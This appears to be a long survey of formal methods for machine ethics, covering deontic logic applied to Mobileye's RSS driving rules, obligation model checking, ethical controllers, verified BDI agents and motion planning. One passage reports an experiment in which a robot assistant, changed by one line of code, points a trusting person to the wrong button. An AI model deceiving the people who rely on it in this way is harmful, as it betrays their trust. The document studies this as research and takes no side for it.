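A designer who has lost the duty to avoid collisions might try to restore it by lowering the collision's value from 0 to, say, minus one million. This has no effect, because dominance depends only on which of two values is higher, and keeping speed is still better when the car ahead drives on. The duty returns only if the designer reduces the value of that lucky history from 10 to 8 or less. In this logic, protecting a duty requires limiting the reward for risks that turn out well, however large the penalty for an accident.

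*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Makarova and Abbas, 2025) uses a successor called Expected Act Utilitarianism, in which the optimal action is the one with the highest expected value, so the size of the penalty matters. With the 10 in place and a collision worth 0, braking is better only if the chance that the car ahead stops is above about 22%. If a collision is worth minus 1,000, that threshold falls to about 0.2%.

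The new logic can also express duties that no action could fulfil with certainty, such as reaching a goal and avoiding a pit with a probability of at least 0.5. Makarova and Abbas note that such thresholds may look arbitrary, but that engineers often derive them from component failure rates. Unlike dominance, however, this approach requires someone to supply probabilities for what other people will do. *From Actions to Obligations* (2026) takes a similar approach, basing obligation on expected moral value, which has the same mathematical form as expected utility.

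When obligations are derived from values, anything that happens in every best history becomes an obligation, including things the designer never considered. In the braking example, the car ought to avoid a collision and also to wear down its brake pads. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas accept this. In their example, a statement about the motor's energy consumption becomes an obligation because it is a necessary condition of the best outcome. Anyone reading a list of derived obligations therefore has to separate the moral requirements from the by-products.

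The source of the values matters too. Makarova and Abbas imagine a home-care robot that earns more reward the faster it gives a medication reminder, helps with a shower and makes a simple breakfast. The fastest order may conflict with custom, since breakfast usually follows the shower, and medication follows breakfast except on fasting days. If the engineers derived obligations from this reward, the robot would have a duty to do the tasks in the fastest order. Makarova and Abbas therefore use one reward for the mission and a separate, implicit one for the norms, and train the robot to pursue the first within the limits of the second.

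### Mobileye's driving rules

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of rules for automated cars from the driving-technology company Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present it as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care in tort law. There are five rules:

1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Do not move into another car's lane in a reckless way.
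3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and do not seize it.
4. Take extra care wherever something blocks the view.
5. Prevent a crash whenever this is possible without bringing about a different one.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance between two cars in the same lane:

`d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2·b) − u²/(2·B)`

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during its response time t and then brakes at a comfortable rate b, while the front car brakes at up to B. If the formula gives a negative result, the minimum distance is zero. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes example values of 0.3 seconds for t and 2, 4 and 8 m/s² for a, b and B. With both cars travelling at 72 km/h, the formula gives about 34 metres.

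Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there will be no collisions on a multi-lane road if every car responds as the rules require. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument, to prove that cars following the rules will not collide along the lane. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas instead ask which duties and permissions the rules imply. They leave out the equations of motion and consider only the choices of a high-level planner, such as changing lanes.

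They translate the first three rules and set aside the fourth and fifth as too vague, although Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define the fifth mathematically. They also add a sixth, based on a passage in which Mobileye's researchers argue that a car should not have to wait for a perfect gap before changing lanes. In 2020 they wrote this as an obligation not to wait deliberately, so a car that waited out of caution would breach it. In 2021 they made it a permission, which leaves a cautious car free to wait. The English sentence supports either reading.

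#### Rewriting the right-of-way rule

Under the first version of the third rule, each car ought to see to it that it does not take the right of way. A car takes the right of way if it proceeds when not everyone else has given way. To comply, it must either not proceed or have everyone else give way.

The trouble comes from a general result in the logic. If an agent ought to ensure A or B, and A has become impossible, it ought to ensure B. Suppose a car is sliding on a wet road and cannot avoid proceeding. It can now comply only if everyone else gives way, so it ought to ensure that they do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this unreasonable because the car cannot control the others.

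Two statements replace the rule. Each car ought to see to it that it never proceeds without having been granted the right of way, and the cars as a group ought to see to it that some car is granted it. Without the group duty, all the cars could comply by waiting at the junction forever.

The new version no longer refers to what each of the other drivers does, but the repair is incomplete. "If not granted, do not proceed" is logically equivalent to "granted, or not proceeding", so the general result still applies, and a sliding car ought to see to it that it has been granted the right of way. To avoid this, the rule would need an exception for cars that have lost control.

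The logical version also depends on what "granted" means. In Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example, a car has a green light but another car is stuck in the junction, and the first car must brake if it has room. Mobileye's *Responsibility sensitive safety unwritten rules of the road* likewise explains the rule as a warning to watch for vehicles that fail to yield. The logical version covers this case only if "granted" means that the other drivers have made way. If it means that the light is green, the car may drive into the blocked junction.

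#### Facilitating an accident between others

The best-known result of the analysis concerns accidents between two other cars. A driver who brakes repeatedly may make the car behind do the same, until a third car runs into the second. A driver who suddenly crosses two lanes may startle a neighbour into hitting someone else. In both cases the driver who started it touches nobody. The derivation has five steps:

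1. Let F be an accident between two other cars that the automated car is able to facilitate.
2. The car facilitates the accident if it deliberately sees to it that F happens.
3. The car refrains if it deliberately sees to it that it does not facilitate F.
4. RSS makes a car responsible only for accidents between itself and another car, so the car may refrain from refraining.
5. By a theorem of Horty's, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing, so the car may facilitate F.

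The theorem in the last step is sound, and the argument depends on the fourth step. To support that step, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite two remarks in the Mobileye paper, namely that a car can work out its proper response to each other car separately, and that the resulting instructions never conflict. These remarks describe a method of calculation and do not permit a car to cause accidents between others. The derivation therefore assumes that the pairwise rules allow whatever they do not forbid. Accepting this assumption already means accepting the conclusion, because permission to refrain from refraining from an action is permission to do it.

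The second step also makes a strong assumption. To "see to it" that an accident happens, the car must take an action after which the accident occurs in every possible history. Repeated braking rarely does this, because the drivers behind could keep their distance, so by the logic's definition the driver in that example has not seen to the accident. A logic with probabilities would suit the case better, because it could describe an action that makes an accident between others more likely.

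Mobileye does not seem to have replied to the argument directly, but Hasuo's account of RSS suggests a possible reply. Each road user may assume that the others follow the principles, and if there is a collision, whoever broke them is liable. In the chain of braking cars, the third driver is to blame for following too closely. If all three had responded properly, there would have been no accident.

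This settles who pays for the damage, but it doesn't show that the first driver was right to keep braking. Two people can be at fault for one crash, and RSS has no way to express that. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018), which restates the rules formally, defines responsibility only between the two cars that collide. Mobileye's *Paving the way toward safer roads for all*, which predates the logical analysis, challenged critics to find an accident in which RSS assigns blame contrary to common sense. It reported finding none among 37 types of crash that cover over 99% of the six million crashes in a US government study. The case of the driver who brakes needlessly is a plausible example, at least for people who think that driver deserves part of the blame.

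Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye had a practical reason for keeping the rules pairwise. They consider an extra duty for a front car to speed up a little when another approaches fast from behind. That duty could conflict with the front car's duty to brake for the car ahead. To resolve such conflicts, the software would have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computing and needs a different safety proof. A duty not to endanger third parties could have the same drawbacks.

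Later work has tried to measure such influence without using blame. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) calculates, without probabilities, how far one road user restricts what another can do. It also argues that RSS cannot ascribe responsibility for past interactions, whereas Hasuo lists attributing liability among the first uses of RSS. They disagree partly over what "responsibility" means. RSS can identify which of two colliding cars broke a rule, but it cannot measure how much a third car contributed.

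### How duties carry over in time

If a robot ought to do something by tomorrow and doesn't do it today, it seems obvious that the duty remains. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas show that in this logic it often does not. One plausible pattern turns out to be invalid:

`ought (next p) → next (ought p)`

This means that if the agent ought now to ensure that p is true at the next moment, then at the next moment it ought to ensure p. Suppose a car ought to be in its own lane one second from now, but it pulls out to overtake. A second later it is in the opposite lane, and no available action can put it in its own lane at that same moment. The original duty has therefore lapsed, and the car has a new duty to return to its lane.

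The pattern becomes valid with one more condition:

`ought (next p) and the agent acts optimally → next (ought p)`

The proof starts from the fact that an optimal action must guarantee that p is true at the next moment. If the agent takes such an action, p is true in every history that remains, including all the optimal ones, so the agent still ought to ensure it. The pattern is therefore weak, because the duty carries over only after the agent has made failure impossible.

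An everyday example is a person who ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow. If they stay at home today, it seems they ought to go tomorrow. The logic guarantees this only if staying at home was an optimal choice. If it was not, they ought to go tomorrow only in models whose values make the visit the best thing to do then. The logic does not automatically carry over an unfulfilled duty, so a designer who wants a care robot to make up for missed tasks has to build this into the values.

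### Checking whether a system has an obligation

Engineers usually model a controller as an automaton, a network of states joined by transitions, rather than as an infinite tree. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas label each transition with an action and a weight, and choose a way to combine the weights along a run into a single value. If the weights are times to collision, for instance, the value of a run can be its smallest weight, which measures how close the run came to a collision. The value can also be a long-run average or a sum in which later weights count for less.

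Their algorithm decides whether the agent has a given obligation in a given state:

1. For each action available in that state, build a copy of the automaton in which every run begins with that action.
2. Find the lowest and highest value of any run in each copy.
3. Discard an action if another action's lowest value is above its highest.
4. For each remaining action, use an ordinary model checker to test whether every run satisfies the required condition.
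5. If all of them pass, the agent has the obligation. If any fails, it does not.

With the first set of values in the braking example, the value of braking ranges from 7 to 8 and that of keeping speed from 0 to 6. The algorithm discards keeping speed, finds no collision after braking and confirms the obligation. With the second set, the value of keeping speed ranges from 0 to 10, so the algorithm keeps both actions, finds the collision and reports that there is no obligation.

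Comparing ranges is stricter than the definition of dominance, which compares the actions separately for each thing that other agents might do. Suppose the lucky history is worth 7.5. Braking is then better whether or not the car ahead stops (8 against 7.5 in one case, 7 against 0 in the other), so by the definition the car ought to avoid collision. But the range from 0 to 7.5 overlaps the range from 7 to 8, so the algorithm discards neither action and finds no obligation. Comparing ranges can therefore miss a duty to avoid collisions but will not produce a false one.

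The amount of computation is at most proportional to `2s(T + c + T·2^f)`, where s is the largest number of transitions out of any state, T is the number of states and transitions, c is the computation needed to find the lowest and highest values, and f is the length of the condition. Apart from c, the computation grows in proportion to the size of the model, but each symbol added to the condition can double the last term. Conditional obligations take more computation because the algorithm must follow separate paths for as many steps as the condition covers. With four transitions from each state and a condition that covers five steps, there can be 1,024 paths.

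### The highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried the method on a published controller that lets a car join a motorway, cruise and leave, or safely abandon the attempt to join. The controller's design rules out collisions if every car uses it. Their model allows for cars that do not use it, so the collision state can be reached from almost every other state.

The controller can join the motorway, reach the exit within four steps and complete a journey without a collision, so it can carry out its mission. But it is obliged to avoid collisions only in the state where it has given up trying to join. In this logic, an agent is obliged to ensure only what it can guarantee alone, and in every other state another driver could hit the car whatever the controller does.

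Adding the condition "provided that no collision ever happens" does not help, even though it makes the statement sound like a tautology. The condition affects only which histories the algorithm compares when it looks for the best actions. Those actions must still guarantee safety in all their histories, including those the condition left out.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants to hold a car to a duty of care on a busy road. One response is to weaken the duty, so that the car must only refrain from deliberately causing a collision. Another is to change what "ought implies can" means. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) notes that most of the philosophers it discusses favour a version of this principle either weaker or stronger than the one in the traditional logic. It develops proof systems for a range of alternatives. A third is to assign the duty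 to both cars jointly, since both have to act to prevent a crash.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then changed the model so that the car can merge politely or impolitely, and a collision can now happen only if the car refuses to yield while another driver is determined to be aggressive. They also tried two sets of weights.

| Statement | Original model | New model, yielding has most weight | New model, not yielding is also optimal |
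|---|---|---|---|
| The car ought not to collide at the next step | No | Yes, while passing the entry | No |
| The car may leave the motorway early | Yes | No, after a polite merge | Not reported |
| The car may refrain from defensive driving | Yes, but trivially | No | Yes |
| The car may deliberately drive undefensively | No | No | Yes |

The last two columns describe the same car on the same road, with the same available actions but different weights. One set of weights gives the car a duty not to collide at the next step, and the other replaces that duty with permission to drive aggressively. The table includes early exit because the vehicle might be an ambulance. In the second column, the weights that favour polite driving also take away the car's permission to leave the motorway early, even in an emergency. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas call this an ethically difficult position. They found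 it by checking a specific permission, and a designer who tested only for collisions would have missed it.

### Having an obligation and meeting it

A positive result from this algorithm means that the designer's values impose the duty, not that the car will fulfil it. In the second column, the car ought not to collide at the next step, but it can still refuse to yield. A controller that refuses breaches the duty, and the algorithm would still report that the duty exists.

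Makarova and Abbas distinguish having an obligation from meeting it. An agent has an obligation if the optimal policy would satisfy it, and meets the obligation if it acts optimally. A controller that perfectly maximised the designer's values would meet all its obligations, so engineers would only have to check whether those obligations were the right ones. Real controllers use approximations, hand-written shortcuts and learned components, so engineers also have to check what the program chooses.

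The opposite mistake is to treat a clean record as evidence of good values. When the lucky history is worth 10, the following car has no duty to avoid a collision, so it can crash without a breach and still get a perfect score in an audit that only counts breaches.

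## Building and checking the part of the software that decides

A machine fulfils its duties only if its decision layer chooses the right actions. Engineers have built ethical decision layers in different ways, and some designs are much easier to check than others.

### Rules first, then simulation

Trentesaux and Karnouskos propose an "ethical controller" for trains and factories. It first classifies the situation, meaning the combination of an event and the current state of the system, and then follows one of three strategies:

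- In a normal situation with no ethical risk, the ordinary control software runs. A safety filter limits its commands, for example by capping the speed.
- In a situation that the designers foresaw and that carries an ethical risk, the controller applies their rules. If the rules allow several actions, or none, it simulates the possible actions and compares the consequences.
- In an unknown situation, no rule applies. The controller simulates a set of default responses and picks the one with the best result.

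The burning train's designers had foreseen a fire in a tunnel. Their rules allowed all three stopping places, so the controller compared them in simulation and chose the end of the tunnel.

The factory's designers planned for only one fire at a time, so when two break out at once with 37 workers inside, the controller has to try its default responses.

| Response | Saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
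| Sound the alarm and open all doors | 28 | 9 |
| Sound the alarm and send everyone to the west exit | 32 | 5 |
| Sound the alarm and send everyone to the north exit | 21 | 16 |
| Sound the alarm and send everyone to the east exit | 12 | 25 |

The controller sends everyone west. As with the train, there is only one crude simulation per response, so the difference between 5 and 9 casualties is weak evidence that guidance helps. The difference is larger for the east exit, where sending people the wrong way kills nearly three times as many as giving no directions. A controller could make this mistake if a faulty sensor reported a fire in the wrong place. The simulation also assumes that every worker obeys. To give directions, the factory must track where its workers are, which Trentesaux and Karnouskos recognise as an ethical problem in itself.

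Trentesaux and Karnouskos want the controller to rely on default responses as rarely as possible. It records each time it uses one, and engineers later confirm or correct the response and add the situation to the classifier of every machine in the fleet. The classifier is a weak point because if it labels a dangerous situation as normal, the controller uses neither the ethical rules nor the simulation. Trentesaux and Karnouskos suggest using formal methods to ensure that every listed situation has at least one permissible decision, but they do not carry out such a check.

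### Simulating every action

In 2014, the roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues published a design that uses simulation for every decision. Their "consequence engine" intercepts the robot's choice of action, simulates each available action and passes on only the acceptable ones. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) describes the design and the early experiments.

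The experiments used e-pucks, which are small, simple robots, and a motion-tracking system. One e-puck had to reach a target without falling into a hole, while one or two others stood in for people and drove towards the hole. The first robot could save another only by getting in its way, which triggered the other robot's collision avoidance and turned it aside.

Winfield's team suggested scoring the outcome of each action for each individual as 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into the hole. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes any safe action. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous for the person, even if that means a collision. The physical robots used a weighted sum that also accounted for the distance to the target.

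The robot never fell into the hole. When one person was in danger, it diverted them every time. The results with two people were much worse:

| Two people in danger | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Robot saved both | 9% |
| Robot saved exactly one | about 49% |
| Robot saved neither | about 42% |

The outcome depended on noise, on which "person" moved first and on whether the robot had time to reach both. Dennis and her co-authors give the percentages but not the number of runs, so the margin of error is unknown. The robot still lost both people in roughly two runs out of five, although it had never failed when only one was in danger. A robot that ignored one of them and went straight to the other might have done better.

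For their own version, Dennis and her co-authors turned the scoring into a filter. Let S(a, h) be the total severity of the predicted outcomes of action a for individuals of type h, such as humans. The filter keeps an action a only if

`S(a, h) ≤ S(a′, h) for every other available action a′`

The engine applies this filter first for humans and then, among the remaining actions, for robots. Ordinary software then picks whichever action is left that brings the robot closest to its target. Suppose the robot can either drive on and let a person fall, which scores 10 for the person and 0 for the robot, or block the person's path and cause a collision, which scores 4 for each. The filter for humans keeps only the second action, so the robot's score makes no difference.

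This strict order is easy to check but inflexible. A robot cannot move slightly too close to someone to avoid its own destruction, because any bad effect on the human outweighs any bad effect on the robot. The scores also stay the same in every context, and the engine looks only one action ahead.

### Ranking plans by the principles they break

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program organised around three kinds of data. Its beliefs are only stored statements about the world, such as "the field is empty", and may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. The programmer writes plans that set out what the agent should do given particular beliefs and goals.

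In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe such an agent for an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. Its four principles, in order of importance, are not to harm people, not to harm animals, not to damage the aircraft, and not to damage property. The planning software proposes landing sites and labels each with the principles that landing there would break.

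| Landing place | Principle broken |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field with people in it | Do not harm people |

The agent prefers the plan that breaks the fewest and least serious principles. It takes the empty field if there is one and lands among people only if it has no other option. The labels make the road and the power lines equally bad, even though power lines could easily damage the aircraft too, and the policy treats damage to the aircraft as worse than damage to property. The agent doesn't check the labels, so whoever writes the labelling software makes part of the ethical decision.

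Unlike the consequence engine, this agent leaves predicting harm to other software and only compares the results, which makes its reasoning short and readable. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) uses this property in a design for a rover that inspects a nuclear waste store. An inspector could ask why the rover can't go to a certain point. The agent would try out the instruction internally, find that the point is too close to a storage drum, and give that as the reason.

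A learned decision layer has no such chain of statements. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) therefore recommends explicit logic for high-level decisions in safety-critical systems, and machine learning for tasks that are hard to express as rules, such as recognising objects. The drawback of explicit logic is that someone has to write all the statements and plans by hand.

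### Checking the agent's program

In ordinary model checking, engineers write a model of the software and search that. The model may differ from the program that eventually runs on the machine. Program model checking avoids this by searching the program itself. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, set out how to do this for BDI agents. For the aircraft, the procedure runs as follows:

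1. List everything the agent can learn from outside. Here this is which of the four landing places are available and which principle each would break.
2. Replace the sensors and the planning software with a small program that supplies every combination of these inputs. Four places that may or may not be available give 16 combinations.
3. State the property to check, for example: "whenever the agent chooses the road, it believes that no empty field is available".
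4. Run the agent's own code on a modified Java virtual machine, the software layer that executes Java programs. Wherever the run could continue in more than one way, the virtual machine follows every branch in turn.
5. Test the property in each state that the program reaches. If it fails, the checker returns a counterexample. If it never fails, engineers have a proof for this program and these inputs.

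Dennis and Fisher used this method to check that the aircraft lands on a public road only when it has no empty field to land in, and to check its other choices. Earlier work with the same method proved more generally that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one, and that if every plan breaks a principle, it picks the least unethical one.

They also describe a robot that guards a person who may walk into danger. They used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws as a test code of ethics, under which a robot must first protect humans, second obey them, and third protect itself. The checker supplied two or three possible tasks and tried every way each pair could compare under a law: the first task is better, the second is better, or they are equal. With three tasks, a single law allows up to 27 combinations. They proved that if the robot picks a task that breaks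 the third law, every alternative breaks the first or the second.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield checked the consequence engine similarly. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a person falls, the robot falls, a person is in a collision, or the robot is in a collision. This gives 65,536 cases. They proved that the engine selects an action it predicts will make a person fall into the hole only if it predicts that every other action will too.

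Neither the 2015 paper nor the 2024 one reports how many states the checker visited or how long it took. These figures matter for larger systems because program model checking is typically much slower than ordinary model checking.

### What the proof covers

An engineer would like to prove that nothing bad ever happens. In the notation of temporal logic, with □ for "always", this is

`□ ¬bad`

Dennis and colleagues prove a statement about the agent's beliefs instead:

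`□ B ¬bad`

This means the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. They argue that this is the right target for the decision layer because, above all, the agent must never deliberately make a choice it believes to be unsafe. An inquiry would judge a human pilot in the same way, by the information available in the cockpit.

The proof therefore covers the choice, given the beliefs and the range of inputs the checker supplied, but not whether the beliefs are true. If the camera misses a crowd, the aircraft can land on people without violating any property proved about it.

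Engineers can close part of this gap by adding assumptions. If they assume that every field the agent believes to be empty really is empty, they can derive a conclusion about where the aircraft lands. Dennis and her co-authors prefer this to one large model of the machine and its surroundings, where similar assumptions are hidden in the details. The people who test the sensors know exactly what to check when an assumption is stated separately.

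A proof about a robot's choices also doesn't guarantee good results, even when the robot's beliefs are true. To check the consequence engine in an environment, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield recreated the hole experiment on a five-by-five grid. The robot could reach any square in one move, and each of two people had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole at each step. They proved, for each person, that if the robot believes that person is in danger and believes it has a clear path to them, it never comes to believe that they are in the hole. Yet a probability calculation on the same program gave the second person about a 72% chance of falling in.

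Both results are correct. The robot always began by moving to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its target. From there, the hole lay between the robot and the second person, so the robot had no clear path and the proved property did not apply. The mistake was the first move, which an engine that looks only one action ahead could not detect. The 72% figure is partly a product of the crude grid and is weak evidence about the physical robots.

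The check also covers a limited range of inputs. In its 65,536 combinations, each kind of harm occurs at most once per action. The engine adds up the scores of everyone affected, so with scores of 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall, an action that causes collisions with three people totals 12 and an action that lets one person fall totals 10. The engine would let the person fall, which violates the property that the checker had proved only for the combinations it covered. Filtering out actions that lead to falls before considering collisions would solve this.

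An agent can also follow an ethical theory correctly and still do the wrong thing. Dennis and Fisher report this of a smart home that used the principle of double effect. This doctrine from Catholic theology permits some actions with bad side effects, but forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The home could switch on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Its designers valued the lights at −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety at 10.

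A fire then breaks out at night. The lights would let people see their way out to safety. Having the lights on is therefore a bad effect that serves as the means to a good one, so the home may not use them and does not evacuate anyone. The published values also break another condition of the doctrine, that no intended effect may have a negative value. The developers had not expected either problem, and a stakeholder who approved the values one by one would probably have missed them too. The developers could not agree on a solution at the time. They now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate, later effect of the lights being on, which would remove both problems.

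Dennis and Fisher conclude that engineers should check whether the program follows its ethical theory, as in the proofs about the least bad plan. They say engineers should also check whether the theory and its settings give the right answer in particular situations, such as a fire by day and a fire by night.

### Undecidable questions and slow ones

No general method can answer certain questions about programs. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) base a moral problem on one such question in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. An engineer with a criminal past delivers the control software for a railway switch, along with all its source code. A robot must detain her if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and otherwise release her. The robot has all the information, nothing happens by chance, and exactly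 one choice is right. Even so, no program can make the right choice for all possible switch software.

The argument relies on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program eventually stops. The rest follows in five steps:

1. Take any program B and an input y, and ask whether B ever stops when it runs on y.
2. Write switch software that, when it receives a signal of length n, simulates the first n steps of B on y.
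3. If B stops within those steps, the software sends the train onto the occupied track. Otherwise it does no harm.
4. Some signal therefore makes the software dangerous if, and only if, B eventually stops.
5. A robot that could always judge the software correctly could solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The switch software always finishes in a time proportional to the length of the signal, so restricting engineers to fast programs would not help.

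The result is about all possible programs and signals of any length. Englert and his co-authors point out that it is a worst-case result and that the difficult cases may be rare. A manufacturer has to verify only one program and can write it so that verification is possible. The robot could also detain the engineer whenever it fails to find a proof within a time limit. It would then never release dangerous software but would sometimes detain an innocent person.

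Englert and his co-authors recommend that manufacturers supply a specification, the software and a proof that a computer can check. Checking a finished proof is routine, but finding one may not be, so this leaves the task of finding it to the manufacturer, who is best able to design the software with a proof in mind. Decision layers with a fixed, finite set of inputs avoid the problem. Examples include the aircraft's, with 16 combinations, the consequence engine's, with 65,536, and any set of rules with a fixed number of true-or-false conditions.

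A finite search can still take too long. In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examines problems from outcome-based, duty-based and virtue ethics. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the time to solve it grows no faster than a fixed power of its size. Most of the problems Stenseke analyses are not tractable, especially if the machine has to find the best possible answer.

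In the factory fire, the controller compared four responses, three of which each sent everyone to a single exit. Sending different workers to different exits would be natural, but 37 workers and three exits allow about 450 million billion assignments. Simulating a billion of them per second would take about 14 years. If the workers never got in each other's way, the controller could choose each worker's exit separately, with only 111 comparisons. In a real evacuation they crowd the doors, so the best exit for one worker depends on where the others go.

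Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible and that designers have to settle for an answer that is good enough in the time available. The systems described here already do so. The train chooses among three stopping places, the factory among four responses and the aircraft among four landing places. They avoid the computational problem because people shortened the list of options beforehand, but the best action may not be on that list.

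### Enforcing rules while the machine runs

Another approach leaves the existing decision software in place and adds a layer that overrides it when a rule requires. De Sanctis and colleagues built such a layer, SLEEC@run.time, for their rehabilitation robot. It runs in a loop:

1. A monitor reads the robot's sensor data and translates it into the conditions that appear in the rules, such as "the room is too warm".
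2. When a condition changes, an enforcer evaluates the rules and works out which obligations now apply.
3. An executor translates each obligation into tasks and passes them to the robot's own task manager, which drops its earlier plans to carry them out.

The rules are in a separate formal model that the software executes directly, so staff can replace them without rewriting the robot's mission software or stopping the robot. But a check made before release covers only the rules in force at that time, so each new version of the rules must be checked separately.

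The software selected the expected obligation in all 750 test cases, which also provided time measurements. A small wheeled robot with limited computing power stood in for the care robot, and the enforcement software ran on a workstation connected by WiFi. The robot received the obligation 76.1 milliseconds after a change in conditions on average, and 104 milliseconds at most. Evaluating the rules took less than 2 milliseconds of that average, and passing data between programs took most of the rest.

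This delay is negligible for a robot that encourages patients to exercise, but a car at 50 km/h would travel about a metre in that time, which could matter in an emergency. The measurement stops when the robot receives the obligation, so it excludes the time a real robot needs to reach a state in which it can safely switch tasks, for example by putting down a tray.

To test how evaluation time changes with more rules, the team generated 110 artificial sets with between 10 and 60 rules and up to 20 clauses per rule. The time grew roughly with the square of the total number of clauses, so doubling the clauses roughly quadrupled it. This growth is tractable by Stenseke's standard. The largest published set they considered has 39 rules for an automated car, and a set of about that size took around 15 milliseconds to evaluate. The software is fast because it looks up an answer for the current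 conditions instead of searching through possible futures.

The demonstration on the humanoid robot covered only the exercise rule. The prototype does not yet implement time limits, so it could not test the one-minute wait in that rule or the five-minute deadline for waking a patient at mealtimes.

De Sanctis and her co-authors define a robot's state as ethically respectful when no rule applies to that state and the rules are complete. Without the second condition, a robot with no rules would always count as ethically respectful. They recognise this, and class a robot with missing rules as one that may reach an unacceptable state from which the software cannot recover it. The enforcement layer cannot detect missing rules, so the people who write the rules still have to look for gaps before release.

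### Changing one line

An ethical layer has to predict what people will do and what would benefit them, and the same predictions can serve other purposes. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this with two small humanoid robots. One played a person who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which brought a reward and which a penalty. The other, the assistant, had this information and could do nothing, go to either button, or point to either button.

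About once a second, the assistant predicted where both robots would end up after each of its five possible actions. It then scored each final position by its distance d, in metres, from the wrong button:

`q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))`

The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and 0.92 half a metre away from it. Vanderelst and Winfield changed only the one line of code that determined which score the assistant tried to maximise.

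| Score to maximise | Person heads for the right button | Person heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The person's | Assistant does nothing | Assistant points to the right button |
| The assistant's own | Assistant goes to the right button itself | Assistant goes to the right button itself |
| The person's, with the sign reversed | Assistant points to the wrong button | Assistant does nothing |

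The last version harms the person without benefiting the assistant. It works because the person trusts the assistant's advice, as the prediction software assumes.

This affects which properties are worth proving. All three versions of the assistant always choose the action with the highest score, so proving that they do would not distinguish the helpful assistant from the harmful one. The property has to cover what happens to the person, for example that the assistant never points to a button it believes to be wrong. Engineers also have to make sure that the program they checked is the one that runs on the machine.

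Vanderelst and Winfield consider making each robot confirm its ethical rules with a secure server, which would disable any robot that failed the check. They doubt that this would stop a determined designer or hacker, and conclude that preventing such misuse requires regulation and law.

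## Putting ethical principles into a motion planner

The aircraft making an emergency landing chose among four places, but a car in traffic has many possible paths. Its motion planner, the part of the decision layer that sets the exact path and speed for the next few seconds, compares many of these paths and repeats the comparison after every small step. For the planner to follow an ethical principle, engineers have to turn the principle into something the planner can calculate for each path.

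### Constraints and costs

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) match two standard tools of control engineering to the two main kinds of ethics. A cost function adds up the drawbacks of each path, and the planner takes the path with the lowest total, as in outcome-based ethics. A constraint excludes a path whatever its advantages, like a rule in duty-based ethics.

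A simple cost function for steering is

`J = C₁ · (sum of squared distances from the desired path) + C₂ · (sum of changes in steering angle)`

If engineers raise the weight C₂, the car steers more gently but strays further from the desired path. They can add ethical terms in the same way, such as a penalty for passing close to a pedestrian.

A planner that uses only costs can trade any goal against any other. Engineers could weight hitting a pedestrian a million times as heavily as a sharp turn of the wheel, but Gerdes and Thornton warn that such unequal weights can make the calculation unstable and produce extreme or rapidly changing commands. They prefer to make avoiding collisions a constraint, so that no gain in comfort or punctuality can outweigh it.

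Constraints and cost functions behave differently when no option is acceptable. If every path breaks some constraint, the problem has no solution and the planner returns no path, although the car still has to act. A planner that minimises a cost function always returns a path, even if every candidate hits someone.

The usual compromise is a soft constraint. The rule holds as long as some path satisfies it. When none does, the software applies a very large penalty for breaking the rule and searches for the path that violates it least. Engineers can also rank rules by giving each a different penalty. Gerdes and Thornton suggest that a car should above all avoid hitting pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, and then any other object.

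This ranking only requires the car to recognise types of object, which suits its imperfect sensors. But the car would cause a great deal of property damage to spare a pedestrian a minor injury. Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept this in return for a clear rule. Predicting injuries has its own dangers. In an example they cite from the engineer Noah Goodall, a car that minimises injury would penalise people for wearing helmets, because it would choose to hit a motorcyclist with a helmet instead of one without.

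Gerdes and Thornton treat traffic laws as costs, since human drivers already weigh them against other aims, for instance when they cross a double line to get round a double-parked van. They simulated a car whose lane is blocked:

| Treatment of the lane boundaries | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Hard constraints, or a very high cost for crossing | Stops and stays there, so the obstruction grows |
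| Low cost for crossing the centre line, where passing is legal | Passes on the left if nothing is coming |
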